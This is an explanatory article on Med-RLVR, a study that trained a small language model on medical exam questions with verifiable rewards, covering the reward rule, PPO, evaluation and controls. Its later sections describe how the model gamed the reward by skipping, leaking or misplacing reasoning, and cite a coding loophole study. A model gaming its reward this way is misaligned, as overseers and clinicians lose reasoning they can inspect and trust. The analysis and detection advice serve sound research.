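# Med-RLVR: training a small language model on medical exam questions with verifiable rewards

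## The model, the exam questions and the reward

Med-RLVR is an experiment in training a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions like those in US medical licensing exams. Sheng Zhang, Qianchu Liu, Guanghui Qin, Tristan Naumann and Hoifung Poon of Microsoft Research published it in February 2025. They rewarded the model for choosing the right option letter in a reply with the required layout. They gave it no examples of medical reasoning and wanted to see whether reasoning would appear anyway, since a model that reasons should pick the right letter more often. Accuracy rose, but the model also learned to earn the reward while writing little or no reasoning in the space meant for it.

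Med-RLVR is named after its training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In reinforcement learning, a model's outputs receive a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For language models, the score had often come from a reward model, a second neural network that learns to predict which outputs people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for refining language models, introduced the term RLVR for a simpler arrangement in which a program, called the verifier, checks each answer and sets the reward. In Tulu 3, the verifier gave 10 points for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, on mathematics problems and on instructions that a program can check.

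### From mathematics to medicine

Med-RLVR followed the example of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started from a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Developers usually continue with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on examples of the desired output. DeepSeek's researchers skipped that step because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried. They rewarded correct final answers and a fixed layout, but did not constrain the content of the reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its answer. During training, the model's average score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning traces grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try alternative approaches.

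Zhang and colleagues asked whether the same thing would happen in medicine. There are reasons to doubt it. A mathematics problem usually contains what a solver needs, but a clinical question depends on facts the model must already have learned, and rewarding the right letter teaches it few new ones. Multiple-choice answers are also easier to guess. A model will rarely guess the numerical answer to a competition problem, but it will guess the right letter out of five about a fifth of the time.

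The method had already been used on some medical questions. The supplement to the later journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), lists 22,000 multiple-choice science questions among DeepSeek's training data. A program scored each answer only on the option chosen. About 7% of the questions, or some 1,600, covered topics outside physics, chemistry and biology, such as health and medicine. Med-RLVR trains only on medical questions and uses a much smaller model. DeepSeek's base model has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), of which 37 billion are active for any one piece of text. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B, a base model from Alibaba with 3 billion parameters.

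However, DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge in the same supplement that their base model had already been trained on a lot of mathematics and code, including many worked-out chains of reasoning. Reinforcement learning could then select good candidates from what the model could already write. When researchers report that reasoning "emerged" from a base model, they mean that it appeared without reasoning examples during this last stage of training.

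### The exam questions

The questions come from MedQA, a dataset that Jin, Pan and colleagues assembled from medical board exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan (*What Disease does this Patient Have?*, 2020). Med-RLVR uses the American part, MedQA-USMLE, named after the United States Medical Licensing Examination. After removing duplicates, Jin and colleagues had 12,723 American questions from real and mock exams, which they divided at random into 10,178 for training, 1,272 for development (checking progress and choosing settings) and 1,273 for the final test.

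Some of the questions ask for a single piece of knowledge. Others describe a patient, often in a long paragraph, and ask for the most likely diagnosis, the best treatment or the mechanism behind a symptom. To answer these, the reader has to work out the condition from the findings and then recall what follows from it. That makes the dataset a sensible place to look for reasoning, though a model may be able to skip these steps by associating a few words in the question with one of the options.

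The American questions circulate in two versions. For their own tests, Jin and colleagues randomly deleted one wrong option from each question, which left four. The notes accompanying the data, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *MedQA* page, describe this four-option version as an addition to the main files. Zhang and colleagues used the version with more options. A copy on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, has five per question, but the sample question printed in the Med-RLVR paper has a sixth, "None of the above". Random guessing gives 25% accuracy with four options and 20% with five, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, and anyone repeating the experiment should count the options in the file they use.

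### The prompt and the reward rule

Each prompt contains a question and an instruction to reason before answering. The reasoning goes between a pair of think tags, and the option letter goes between a pair of answer tags. DeepSeek used the same tags for R1-Zero. The tags let a program find the final answer without interpreting free text, and they show a human reader where the reasoning is supposed to be.

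The verifier then assigns one of three rewards:

- −1 if the reply does not have the valid format, whatever letter it gives;
- 0 if the format is valid and the letter is wrong;
- 1 if the format is valid and the letter is right.

The paper's sample question is about a woman who is 22 weeks pregnant and has had burning on urination for a day. The correct answer is option E, nitrofurantoin, and the other options include ampicillin, ceftriaxone, ciprofloxacin and doxycycline. The three replies below are invented to show how the rule works.

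| Reply | Format | Letter | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between think tags: this looks like a bladder infection; ciprofloxacin and doxycycline are best avoided in pregnancy; nitrofurantoin suits this stage. Between answer tags: E | valid | right | 1 |
| Between think tags: this looks like a bladder infection; ampicillin is safe in pregnancy and should cover it. Between answer tags: A | valid | wrong | 0 |
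| With no tags: "The best choice is E, nitrofurantoin, because it treats bladder infections and suits this stage of pregnancy." | invalid | right | −1 |

The untagged reply is medically better than the reply that chose ampicillin, but it gets a lower reward because a reply must be in the correct format before its letter counts. DeepSeek instead computed separate rewards for accuracy and format and added them with equal weight.

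Because of the gate, a model can gain more reward from learning the reply format than from learning medicine. Suppose the model picks the right letter in a fraction *a* of its replies. Learning the format raises its average reward from −1 to *a*, a gain of 1 + *a*. Learning enough medicine to answer every question correctly then raises the average from *a* to 1, a gain of 1 − *a*. For a model that guesses among five options, *a* is 0.2, so the format adds 1.2 and the medicine adds 0.8. A steep early rise in reward may therefore reflect better formatting and no new medical skill.

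The reward does not depend on the content of the reasoning trace. If the first reply's reasoning were replaced with a false statement about antibiotics, or with irrelevant text, the reward would still be 1 as long as the tags and the letter stayed in place. A lucky guess also gets 1. A reward for a correct answer based on flawed reasoning, or on none, is called a spurious reward. The design assumes that sound reasoning leads to correct letters often enough for training to favour it. DeepSeek's researchers had a good reason to accept the same assumption. They had found that neural reward models, which could in principle judge the reasoning, were open to reward hacking, where a model gets a reward by meeting the written rule but missing its purpose. With a fixed rule, there is no neural reward model to fool, but the model being trained can still exploit whatever the rule omits.

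### How the reward changes the model

Zhang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to turn these scores into changes in the model's 3 billion parameters. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed PPO on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The "policy" is the model in training. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word).

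**Sampling.** Each round of training starts with the current model writing replies to a batch of questions. It draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so two replies to the same question can differ in their reasoning and in the letter they give. PPO uses this variation to improve the model. If the model always gave the same wrong letter to a question, no reply would earn a 1, and the rewards would not favour the right option.

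**Reward and penalty.** The verifier scores the finished reply, and a second term charges the model for drifting away from the base model. The reward at token *t* is

$$r_t = R_t - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}$$

Here *q* is the question with its prompt, *o* is the reply, *o*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and *o*₍<ₜ₎ is the tokens before it. The model in training, with parameters θ, assigns that token the probability π_θ, and the unchanged base model assigns it π_ref. *R*ₜ is the verifier's score of −1, 0 or 1 at the last token and zero at every earlier one. β sets the strength of the penalty. If the base model gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the trained model gives it 0.4, the logarithm of the ratio is about 1.39, so the penalty for that token is about 1.39β.

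The penalty discourages the model from abandoning ordinary language to get more reward. It may also discourage long replies, because PPO adds it up token by token, as DeepSeek's researchers point out in their supplement. For R1-Zero they chose a different algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which puts the penalty directly into the training objective. If a PPO run produces short reasoning traces, the penalty may be part of the reason.

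**Advantage.** A reward of 1 means more on a hard question than on an easy one, so PPO compares each reward with the expected reward. A separate value model learns to predict, from a partly written reply, how much reward is still to come. The advantage is the reward received minus the predicted reward. If the prediction is 0.3 and we ignore the drift penalty, a right answer has an advantage of 0.7, a wrong answer −0.3 and a badly formatted reply −1.3.

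Most PPO software blends observed rewards with the value model's later predictions, and a setting called λ controls the blend. The example above corresponds to λ = 1, with no discount for rewards that arrive late. The value of λ can determine whether a run works. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the common default of 0.95 and nearly matched it at 1.0.

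**The clipped update.** Training then adjusts the parameters to make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. It does so by maximising

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}$$

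*J* is the objective, 𝔼 is the average over sampled questions and replies, |*o*| is the number of tokens in the reply and *A*ₜ is the advantage at token *t*. The old policy, π_old, is the version of the model that wrote the replies, so the ratio ρₜ starts at 1 and changes as the parameters change. The clip function limits the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Schulman and colleagues suggest 0.2 for ε.

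If a token has an advantage of 1, the objective stops growing once the update has made the token 20% more likely, so raising its probability further in that round gains nothing. If a token with an advantage of −1 has become 50% more likely by accident, the minimum selects the unclipped value, −1.5, over the clipped value, −1.2, and the update still lowers the token's probability at full strength. Schulman and colleagues tested the limit on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2, and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. After a few passes over the same replies, PPO discards them, and the updated model writes new ones.

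The reward for the final letter applies to every token in the reply. Reasoning could therefore emerge without examples. If listing the drugs that are unsafe in pregnancy tends to precede the right letter, the model learns to write such lists more often. Training also reinforces any other text that tends to precede the right letter, even if it did nothing to produce that letter.

### Settings, reported and unreported

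Zhang and colleagues ran the training on four Nvidia A100 processors using OpenRLHF, an open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models. They made 10 passes, or epochs, through the training questions, for a total of about 102,000 questions counting repeats. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training made 1.6 passes through its own, larger collection. Ten passes give a model more opportunity to memorise each question's answer letter, so the reward on training questions is weak evidence of medical skill.

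Zhang and colleagues do not give the learning rate (the size of each parameter change), the number of replies sampled per question or the penalty coefficient β, all of which a replication would need. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek reported a learning rate of 0.000003, 16 replies per question and a coefficient of 0.001.

The missing β matters most for interpreting the result. If a 200-token reply has an average log-ratio of 0.1 per token, a β of 0.05 gives a penalty of 1, which cancels the whole reward for a right answer. A β of 0.001 gives a penalty of only 0.02, which does little to limit the model's drift. The Tulu 3 researchers tried values between 0.001 and 0.1, but with a reward of 10, and DeepSeek's figure is for an algorithm that applies the penalty differently, so neither transfers directly to Med-RLVR. In most of the Tulu 3 comparisons, models that drifted further from their starting point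 had lower average scores across a range of tests.

The format checker's code is missing too. "Valid format" could mean that both pairs of tags appear somewhere in the reply, or that they appear once each, in order, with no text outside them. The checker might allow an empty reasoning trace or require a minimum length, and it might accept "E. Nitrofurantoin" or require only the letter. These rules affect which shortcuts are available to the model, which did start writing its reasoning outside the think tags.

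## Judging whether the training worked

*Med-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the trained model on two sets of questions. The in-distribution test used 1,273 MedQA questions, from the same source as the training data. The out-of-distribution test used the 818 health questions in MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark with up to ten options per question. The main comparison was with the same base model after SFT on the same MedQA questions and answers. The two models had similar accuracy on MedQA, but the RLVR model was about 8 percentage points ahead on the MMLU-Pro questions.

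Zhang and colleagues show the accuracies in a bar chart without printed values, so the 8-point gap is the only accuracy figure they state. The chart also includes random guessing and the untrained base model, both when it answered directly and when it was prompted to reason first. The scale ends at 50%, so even the best model answered about half the questions correctly.

### Accuracy and sampling error

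A model's accuracy depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. For accuracy *p* on *n* questions, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model with 50% accuracy on 818 questions, the standard error is about 1.7 points. The standard error of the difference between two models is about 2.5 points if we treat their results as independent, which gives an 8-point gap a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 13 points. Both models answered the same questions, which usually narrows the interval. For example, if one model is right and the other wrong on 30% of the questions, the standard error of the gap falls to 1.9 points. A lucky choice of test questions is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

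The same calculation for the 1,273 MedQA questions gives a standard error of 1.4 points for each model and about 2 points for the difference. Two models with "comparable" measured accuracy on MedQA could therefore differ in true accuracy by a few points in either direction.

Zhang and colleagues computed their error bars by bootstrapping. They drew 1,000 samples from the test results, with replacement, and measured how much the accuracy varied. This captures variation between questions but not between training runs, and they report no repeated runs. Because reinforcement learning depends on randomly sampled replies, a second run with a different random seed could end several points higher or lower. Training each model at least three times and reporting the spread would measure this variation.

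The comparison with the base model is also hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they scored replies without answer tags. The base model often ignored the required format at first. If the scoring program checked only the text between the tags, it would have marked some correct answers wrong, and learning the format alone would have raised the score.

In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured this effect on four 7-billion-parameter models that other researchers had trained with RLVR on mathematics. On general multiple-choice questions, the models scored an average of 22.5 points higher than their base models when graded by programs copied from public code, most of which look for a boxed answer first. When Lyu rescored the same replies with a program that also recognises answers stated in ordinary sentences, the gain fell to 4.0 points, so 82% of the original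 gain came from the answer format. For a 32-billion-parameter model and its base, the share was only about 2%, partly because the base model already boxed its answers when asked.

Lyu's result makes the gain over the base model hard to interpret without the scoring code. A simple check is to report how often the scoring program finds any answer in the base model's replies, then rescore the saved replies with a more lenient program. Lyu's result does not explain Med-RLVR's lead over the SFT model, which had also learned to give its answers in the expected form.

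### Training method or written reasoning?

Zhang and colleagues infer that the SFT model relied on shortcuts that work on MedQA, while the RLVR model learned reasoning that carries over to other questions. The experiment cannot establish this because the SFT model learned from example answers and answered directly, while the RLVR model learned from rewards and wrote out its reasoning first. Either difference, or both, could explain the 8-point gap.

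Two more training runs would separate them:

| Training | Answers directly | Writes reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Med-RLVR's baseline | Missing: SFT on questions with worked explanations |
| RLVR | Missing: RLVR on replies with only an option letter | Med-RLVR |

If RLVR without reasoning matched Med-RLVR on the MMLU-Pro questions, the written reasoning would not be necessary for the gain. If SFT on worked explanations matched it, reinforcement learning would not be necessary for the gain. Another test, which needs no new training, is to insert an empty reasoning trace into the RLVR model's reply so that it answers immediately, then measure how much accuracy it loses.

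The number of options may also have hurt the SFT model. It trained on MedQA questions, where the correct letter is always near the start of the alphabet, but an MMLU-Pro answer can be as late as J. A model that answers directly may have learned to avoid later letters, whatever their content, while one that first names the right drug or diagnosis can then copy its letter. Splitting accuracy by correct letter would show whether this happened.

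The closest test of RLVR without reasoning used medical images. In *Med-R1*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions about scans, photographs and microscope slides. In one version, they rewarded the model for choosing the correct letter and for using a format that included reasoning. In the "No-Thinking" version, they asked only for the letter and gave no reward if the model wrote anything outside the answer tags. They trained a separate model on each of eight image types and tested each model on all eight, then did the same for five question types, such as identifying anatomy or diagnosing disease.

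| Average accuracy | SFT | RLVR with reasoning | RLVR without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across image types | 54.07% | 69.91% | 72.48% |
| Across question types | 63.39% | 74.64% | 75.22% |

These averages include tests on the same type of image or question that the model trained on. Without those tests, RLVR averages 66.1% with reasoning and 68.8% without it across image types, and 69.5% either way across question types. Reasoning therefore gave no overall advantage on unfamiliar types, but both versions scored far higher than SFT. Lai and colleagues suggest that the model relied on general reasoning habits that did not suit medical images.

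This is indirect evidence against crediting Med-RLVR's 8 points to reasoning. Recognising a type of scan may take less reasoning than working through a patient's history. Lai and colleagues also started from an instruction-tuned model, which had already been trained to follow instructions, whereas Med-RLVR started from a base model.

Su, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the other missing comparison in *GMAI-VL-R1*, again on medical images. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model with SFT on 10,000 questions with explanations written by GPT-4o, and another with reinforcement learning on the same questions without the explanations. The SFT model scored higher on the in-distribution test, 66.34% against 61.01%, but the reinforcement learning model scored higher on five out-of-distribution tests, by 0.25 to 7.7 points. So reinforcement learning kept some advantage on unfamiliar questions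 even when the SFT model had also learned to reason in writing.

Su and colleagues then asked their reinforcement-learning model to answer with and without reasoning. On a test of 4,550 questions, it scored 45.07% when answering directly and 43.14% with reasoning. It scored 3 points higher with reasoning on another test, but that test had only 150 questions, too few for the difference to be meaningful. Together, the two image studies suggest that the training method explains at least part of Med-RLVR's lead. How much the written reasoning contributes will remain unknown until someone runs the controls on text questions.

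### Did reasoning emerge?

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that medical reasoning emerged from the base model during training. But they observe that Qwen base models can already reason and mainly fail to put the reasoning in the required format. In their sample reply from the start of training, the model discusses a patient's high blood sugar, suggests a cause, chooses an option and explains why the others are unnecessary, but doesn't use tags. The reasoning may or may not be medically sound, but the model wrote it before learning the format.

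A stronger claim of emergence would need evidence that the model learned a new behavior, such as the self-checking seen in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Zhang and colleagues saw no such behavior, and the model's reasoning traces were much shorter than is usual in mathematics and coding. They suggest that exam questions may require less reasoning. That is plausible, since ruling out four drugs can take only a few sentences, but it also makes these questions a weak test of whether RLVR can produce long reasoning.

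Zhongxi Qiu and colleagues at the Southern University of Science and Technology in China trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Their project notes, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *open-medical-r1* page, record no self-checking in any of the models. The team judged the models' behaviour so similar to Med-RLVR's that it did not publish the results. The notes are a useful second observation, but without accuracies or sample replies, nobody can check how close the match was.

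The team next tried HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical model already trained on written reasoning. This time they saw self-checking, but suspected the model had done it before their training. Its MedQA accuracy also fell from 71.56% to between 54.91% and 56.48%, depending on the training questions, so self-checking is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy.

In the later paper *Open-Medical-R1*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-3-12b-it, an instruction-tuned model from Google, on sets of 500 MedQA questions. They again saw no self-checking, and accuracy on a broad knowledge test rose or fell by less than one point. With so few questions, these results are weak evidence about what longer training would do.

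AlphaMed is the best evidence that a similar reward can lead to longer medical reasoning. In *Beyond Distillation* (May 2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues had Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer each available training question five times and sorted the questions into six levels by the number of correct answers. They then trained the model on 1,200 questions, 200 from each level, with a reward of 1 for a correct letter in an answer box and 0 otherwise. Accuracy on MedQA rose by as much as 15.5 points, and the model wrote its reasoning in numbered steps. In one sample reply, it identifies the illness of a child with a barking cough, describes what the illness looks like on an X-ray, and compares that with each option.

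Liu and colleagues describe these steps as emerging spontaneously, because the reward covered only the final answer. However, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already learned to follow instructions and lay out its answers, which Med-RLVR's base model had not. AlphaMed therefore shows that RLVR can raise accuracy while a model continues to write out its steps, but not that RLVR alone produces those steps. The same recipe, with a larger training set, raised the MedQA accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of Med-RLVR's base model, by 11.55 points, so small size alone does not prevent a large gain. Liu and colleagues' largest model, with 70 billion parameters, reached 87.52% on MedQA.

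The gains are harder to interpret because a model trained only on the easiest questions, which Llama had answered correctly all five times, still beat HuatuoGPT-o1-8B on a difficult test of expert medical knowledge. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B had trained on written reasoning and scored higher than the original Llama model. Questions that a model can already answer are unlikely to teach it much medicine, so the training may mostly have made existing knowledge easier to use. Liu and colleagues warn that high scores obtained this way may not reflect real reasoning ability.

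### Would random rewards have worked too?

Experiments in mathematics have shown that a model's score can rise substantially even when the rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several different rewards, including "spurious" ones that had little or no connection to correctness. In one version, each reply had a 50% chance of a reward whatever it contained. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded.

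The random-reward run shows that most of the second experiment's 29.1-point improvement was available without learning from correct answers. A researcher who ran only the second experiment might credit the whole improvement to that learning. The effect depends heavily on the model, though, and random rewards often gave no improvement in other model families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which limits how much each update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024 before clipping takes effect. A token with a probability of 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, and since a probability cannot exceed 1, the upper limit never applies to it. Random rewards can therefore strengthen what the model already tends to write.

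For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit was writing Python code in its reasoning without running it. During training with uninformative rewards, the share of replies containing code rose from 65% to over 90%. In the earlier version of their paper, Shao and colleagues report that the original model was right in 60.9% of replies with code and 28.0% of those without. If those accuracies had stayed the same, raising the share to 90% would have added about 8 points, and raising it to 100% would have added less than 12. More code can therefore explain only part of the 21.4-point gain.

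Contamination is another possible explanation, since the model may have seen the test problems during its original training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite this test in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in verifiers. On an uncontaminated set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The 2025 study also found that a mismatched prompt format had probably made the base model's starting accuracy look too low, so part of the apparent gain may come from the model adapting to the format.

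*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) argues that random rewards can help even without contamination. Chen et al. found that clipping makes a model more confident in its usual outputs, but that this added confidence alone does not improve accuracy. Gupta and Joshi summarise Chen et al.'s alternative explanation as model strength. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random rewards had very different effects depending on whether the prompt contained mathematics instructions, which suggests that these rewards strengthen abilities the prompt already brings out. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, partly because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

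Med-RLVR shares several features with the experiments in which random rewards helped. It uses a Qwen2.5 model and clipped updates, and its base model could already reason. MedQA had also been public for about four years when Alibaba released Qwen2.5, so the model's original training data may include some MedQA questions. But Shao and colleagues found that smaller models were less likely to benefit from random rewards, and Med-RLVR's model has only 3 billion parameters. AlphaMed's gain on a Llama model is also some reason to think that correct medical answers provide a useful signal. Zhang and colleagues ran no random-reward control, so we don't know how much of Med-RLVR's gain depended on correct answers.

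A control with random rewards would be simple to run. It would keep the penalty for an invalid format but assign a reward of 0 or 1 by coin toss when the format is valid. A second control should give a reward of 1 to every reply with a valid format, to measure the effect of learning the format. If the model from either control scored close to Med-RLVR on the MMLU-Pro questions, most of the 8-point lead over SFT could not be due to rewarding correct medical answers. Gupta and Joshi recommend both controls for RLVR experiments, along with tests on more than one model family.

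## How the model gamed the reward, and how to spot it

Zhang and colleagues read the model's replies at different points in training and divided the run into six stages. They print one sample reply per stage but don't report when each stage began or how many replies matched the stage's description. Many replies in the "direct answer" stage, for example, may still have contained reasoning.

| Stage | Format | Length | Content |
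|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Format failure | No tags | Short | Loose prose, sometimes with reasoning |
| 2. Verbose | Tags in place | Long | A review of the options, one by one |
| 3. Concise | Tags in place | Shorter | Brief reasoning, then the letter |
| 4. Direct answer | Tags in place | Very short trace | The answer comes first, with or without an explanation |
| 5. Reasoning before the think tag | Tags in place, with text in front | Longer again | The options are reviewed before the tag, and only the answer is inside it |
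| 6. Reasoning back inside the tags | Tags in place | Short | A brief explanation, though some replies still game the reward |

The sample from the direct-answer stage is about a 35-year-old man with itchy, watery eyes. The whole reasoning trace reads: "The most appropriate treatment for the patient's symptoms is Ketotifen eye drops." The model then answers B. It doesn't name a diagnosis or explain why ketotifen is better than other options such as the antibiotic ointment or the steroid drops.

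In the example from the next stage, the question describes a 42-year-old woman with abdominal pain and nausea. The model writes that it will go through the options step by step, does so, and starts its concluding sentence before it opens the think tag. Only the end of that sentence, "Obstruction of the cystic duct", is between the think tags.

One question appears in the samples for both the concise stage and the final stage. A 65-year-old man with high blood pressure and asthma has chest pain, and both times the model chooses clopidogrel, a drug that prevents clots. In the concise stage it writes about 100 words, recommending clopidogrel and beta-blockers and then rejecting each of the other four drugs as "not the best choice for this patient". One of those four, propranolol, is a beta-blocker. Doctors would avoid it here because of the asthma, which the model never mentions. In the final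 stage the reasoning is in the right place, but it consists of only 34 words in favour of clopidogrel, with nothing about the alternatives.

### Three behaviours to count separately

The samples and descriptions contain three different behaviours:

- **Answer leakage:** the model states its answer at the start of the trace, before any reasoning. Zhang and colleagues describe traces that open with "The correct answer is C" and then explain the choice.
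- **Skipped reasoning:** the trace only states the answer, as in the eye-drops reply.
- **Misplaced reasoning:** the model reasons outside the think tags, as in the cystic-duct reply.

Each token can depend only on the tokens before it, so an explanation that follows the answer cannot have helped the model choose that answer. In the cystic-duct reply, the review of the options came before the answer, so it may have helped.

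Anyone monitoring a similar run should check the whole reply, because a program that reads only the text between the think tags would count the cystic-duct reply as skipped reasoning. Counting the words outside the tags and inside the trace then makes it easy to find misplaced and skipped reasoning. Answer leakage is harder to detect. A search for the first mention of the chosen option would flag genuine reviews that discuss that option first, and a list of telltale phrases would miss cases, since the model switched to new wordings when Zhang and colleagues penalised early answers. Labelling a random 200 replies by hand at each checkpoint is slower but more reliable. If 10% of them leak the answer, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, small enough to detect a large change.

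### Why the reward rule allowed them

The eye-drops reply has a valid format and presumably the right letter, so it gets a reward of 1, the same as a reply with a full diagnosis. Replies with answer leakage also get 1 for this reason.

Replies with reasoning before the think tag should have failed the format check, at least as Zhang and colleagues describe the format. But if the checker had rejected them, they would have earned −1 and training would have made them rarer. Instead, they became noticeable enough to define a stage. The checker therefore probably accepted them, perhaps because it searched for the tags anywhere in the reply instead of matching the whole reply to the pattern. The prompt also ended before the think tag, so the model was free to write something else first. It is less clear why the model did so. Training may have taught it to write very short traces inside the tags,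 and reasoning before them could raise accuracy without making those traces longer.

Skipping the reasoning costs the model little if reasoning adds little accuracy. Suppose it answers 50% of questions correctly after reasoning and 48% when it answers directly. If every reply has a valid format, the expected rewards are

$$0.50 \times 1 + 0.50 \times 0 = 0.50 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.48 \times 1 + 0.52 \times 0 = 0.48$$

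The difference is only 0.02. The model would need about 5,000 replies of each kind for that difference to reach twice its standard error, so the signal in favour of reasoning is weak in any one batch. A small disadvantage of long replies can also reverse the difference. If 2% of the reasoned replies have a formatting mistake and the direct replies have none, the expected reward for reasoning falls to 0.98 × 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.47, which is less than the expected reward for answering directly.

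The benefit from reasoning may be even smaller than 2 points. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models on four sets of medical questions, including MedQA. They also asked nine of these models, some general and some medical, to answer directly. Prompting those nine to reason first changed their accuracy by a median of −0.4 points. Qwen2.5-7B, a larger relative of Med-RLVR's base model, lost 10.7 points when it reasoned. If reasoning also lowered the accuracy of Med-RLVR's base model, the reward would have favoured direct answers from the start of training.

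Three features of PPO may also have favoured short traces, though nobody has tested this on Med-RLVR. One is the penalty for drifting from the base model. At a coefficient of 0.001, the 200-token reply in the earlier example lost 0.02. A 20-token reply would lose only 0.002, and the 0.018 difference nearly cancels the 0.02 advantage of reasoning. But the coefficient in Med-RLVR is unknown, and a very short reply may have a higher log-ratio per token because the base model would rarely write it.

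The training objective divides by reply length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that this division produces larger updates for short correct replies than for long ones. A token in a correct 20-token reply gets ten times the weight of a token in a correct 200-token reply. Long wrong replies are also penalized less per token than short wrong ones.

The sign of the reward may also affect reply length. According to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), when the setting λ is below 1, PPO favours longer replies if rewards are negative and shorter ones if they are positive. Med-RLVR's replies did grow longer while many still earned −1 for their format, and then became shorter. The sign of the reward would not explain why they grew again when the reasoning moved in front of the think tag.

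### Is a direct answer reward hacking?

Whether a direct answer counts as reward hacking depends on the purpose of the reward. If the reward is meant only to produce correct answer letters, a direct answer is efficient, and Lai and colleagues deliberately trained their "No-Thinking" model to give nothing else. A direct answer is reward hacking if the reward is meant to produce reasoning that a clinician can inspect. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Bin Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) takes this view, and treats answers without prior reasoning and non-standard reasoning formats as the two main forms of reward hacking in medical question answering.

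The Med-RLVR prompt told the model to reason first, and the experiment was fairly clearly meant to test whether medical reasoning would emerge. Skipping the reasoning is therefore hacking here, even when the answer is right. Misplaced reasoning is less clearly hacking. It breaks the requested layout, and software that reads only the trace will miss it, but a clinician could still check the review of the options in the cystic-duct reply for mistakes.

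Answer leakage falls between these cases. Xu and colleagues call a trace "decorative" if it doesn't influence the final letter, and "unfaithful" only if it also misdescribes how the model reached its answer. A decorative explanation can still be useful. If the model states that ketotifen suits an allergy, for example, a doctor can check whether the patient has one. The doctor can then treat the explanation as an argument for the answer, but not as a record of how the model chose it.

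### Does it happen only with multiple choice?

Zhang and colleagues write that nobody had observed direct-answer hacking in mathematics or coding. They suggest it may be unique to multiple-choice questions, where the prompt already contains the right answer among a few candidates. They saw similar patterns in Qwen2.5-7B, so the small size of their main model does not fully explain the hacking.

Evidence against the suggestion appeared the same month. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained models on puzzles about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie. The model has to write out who is who, with no lettered options to choose from. Under their early reward rules, models answered without reasoning, put their reasoning inside the answer tags, or filled the trace with a phrase such as "thinking process here". The possible answers are still limited, though, with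 8 combinations for three islanders and 128 for seven, so a guess can still be right, but less often than with five or six options.

Models can also learn to skip reasoning on programming problems, which have no short list of candidate answers as multiple-choice questions do. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) planted a loophole in the reward for such problems. A program earned the reward if it either passed the tests or contained the keyword "else". A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned to exploit the loophole and stopped writing a reasoning trace altogether. But the researchers had made the reward unusually easy to earn, so the result doesn't show that models skip reasoning on ordinary coding tasks.

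The same researchers found that models relied less on their reasoning traces after training on multiple-choice questions or the islander puzzles, probably because they guessed from the candidate answers. The common cause seems to be an easier way to earn the reward than solving the problem. Multiple-choice questions offer one by default, while coding tasks do so only when the tests or the reward are flawed.

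### Detecting hidden shortcuts with TRACE

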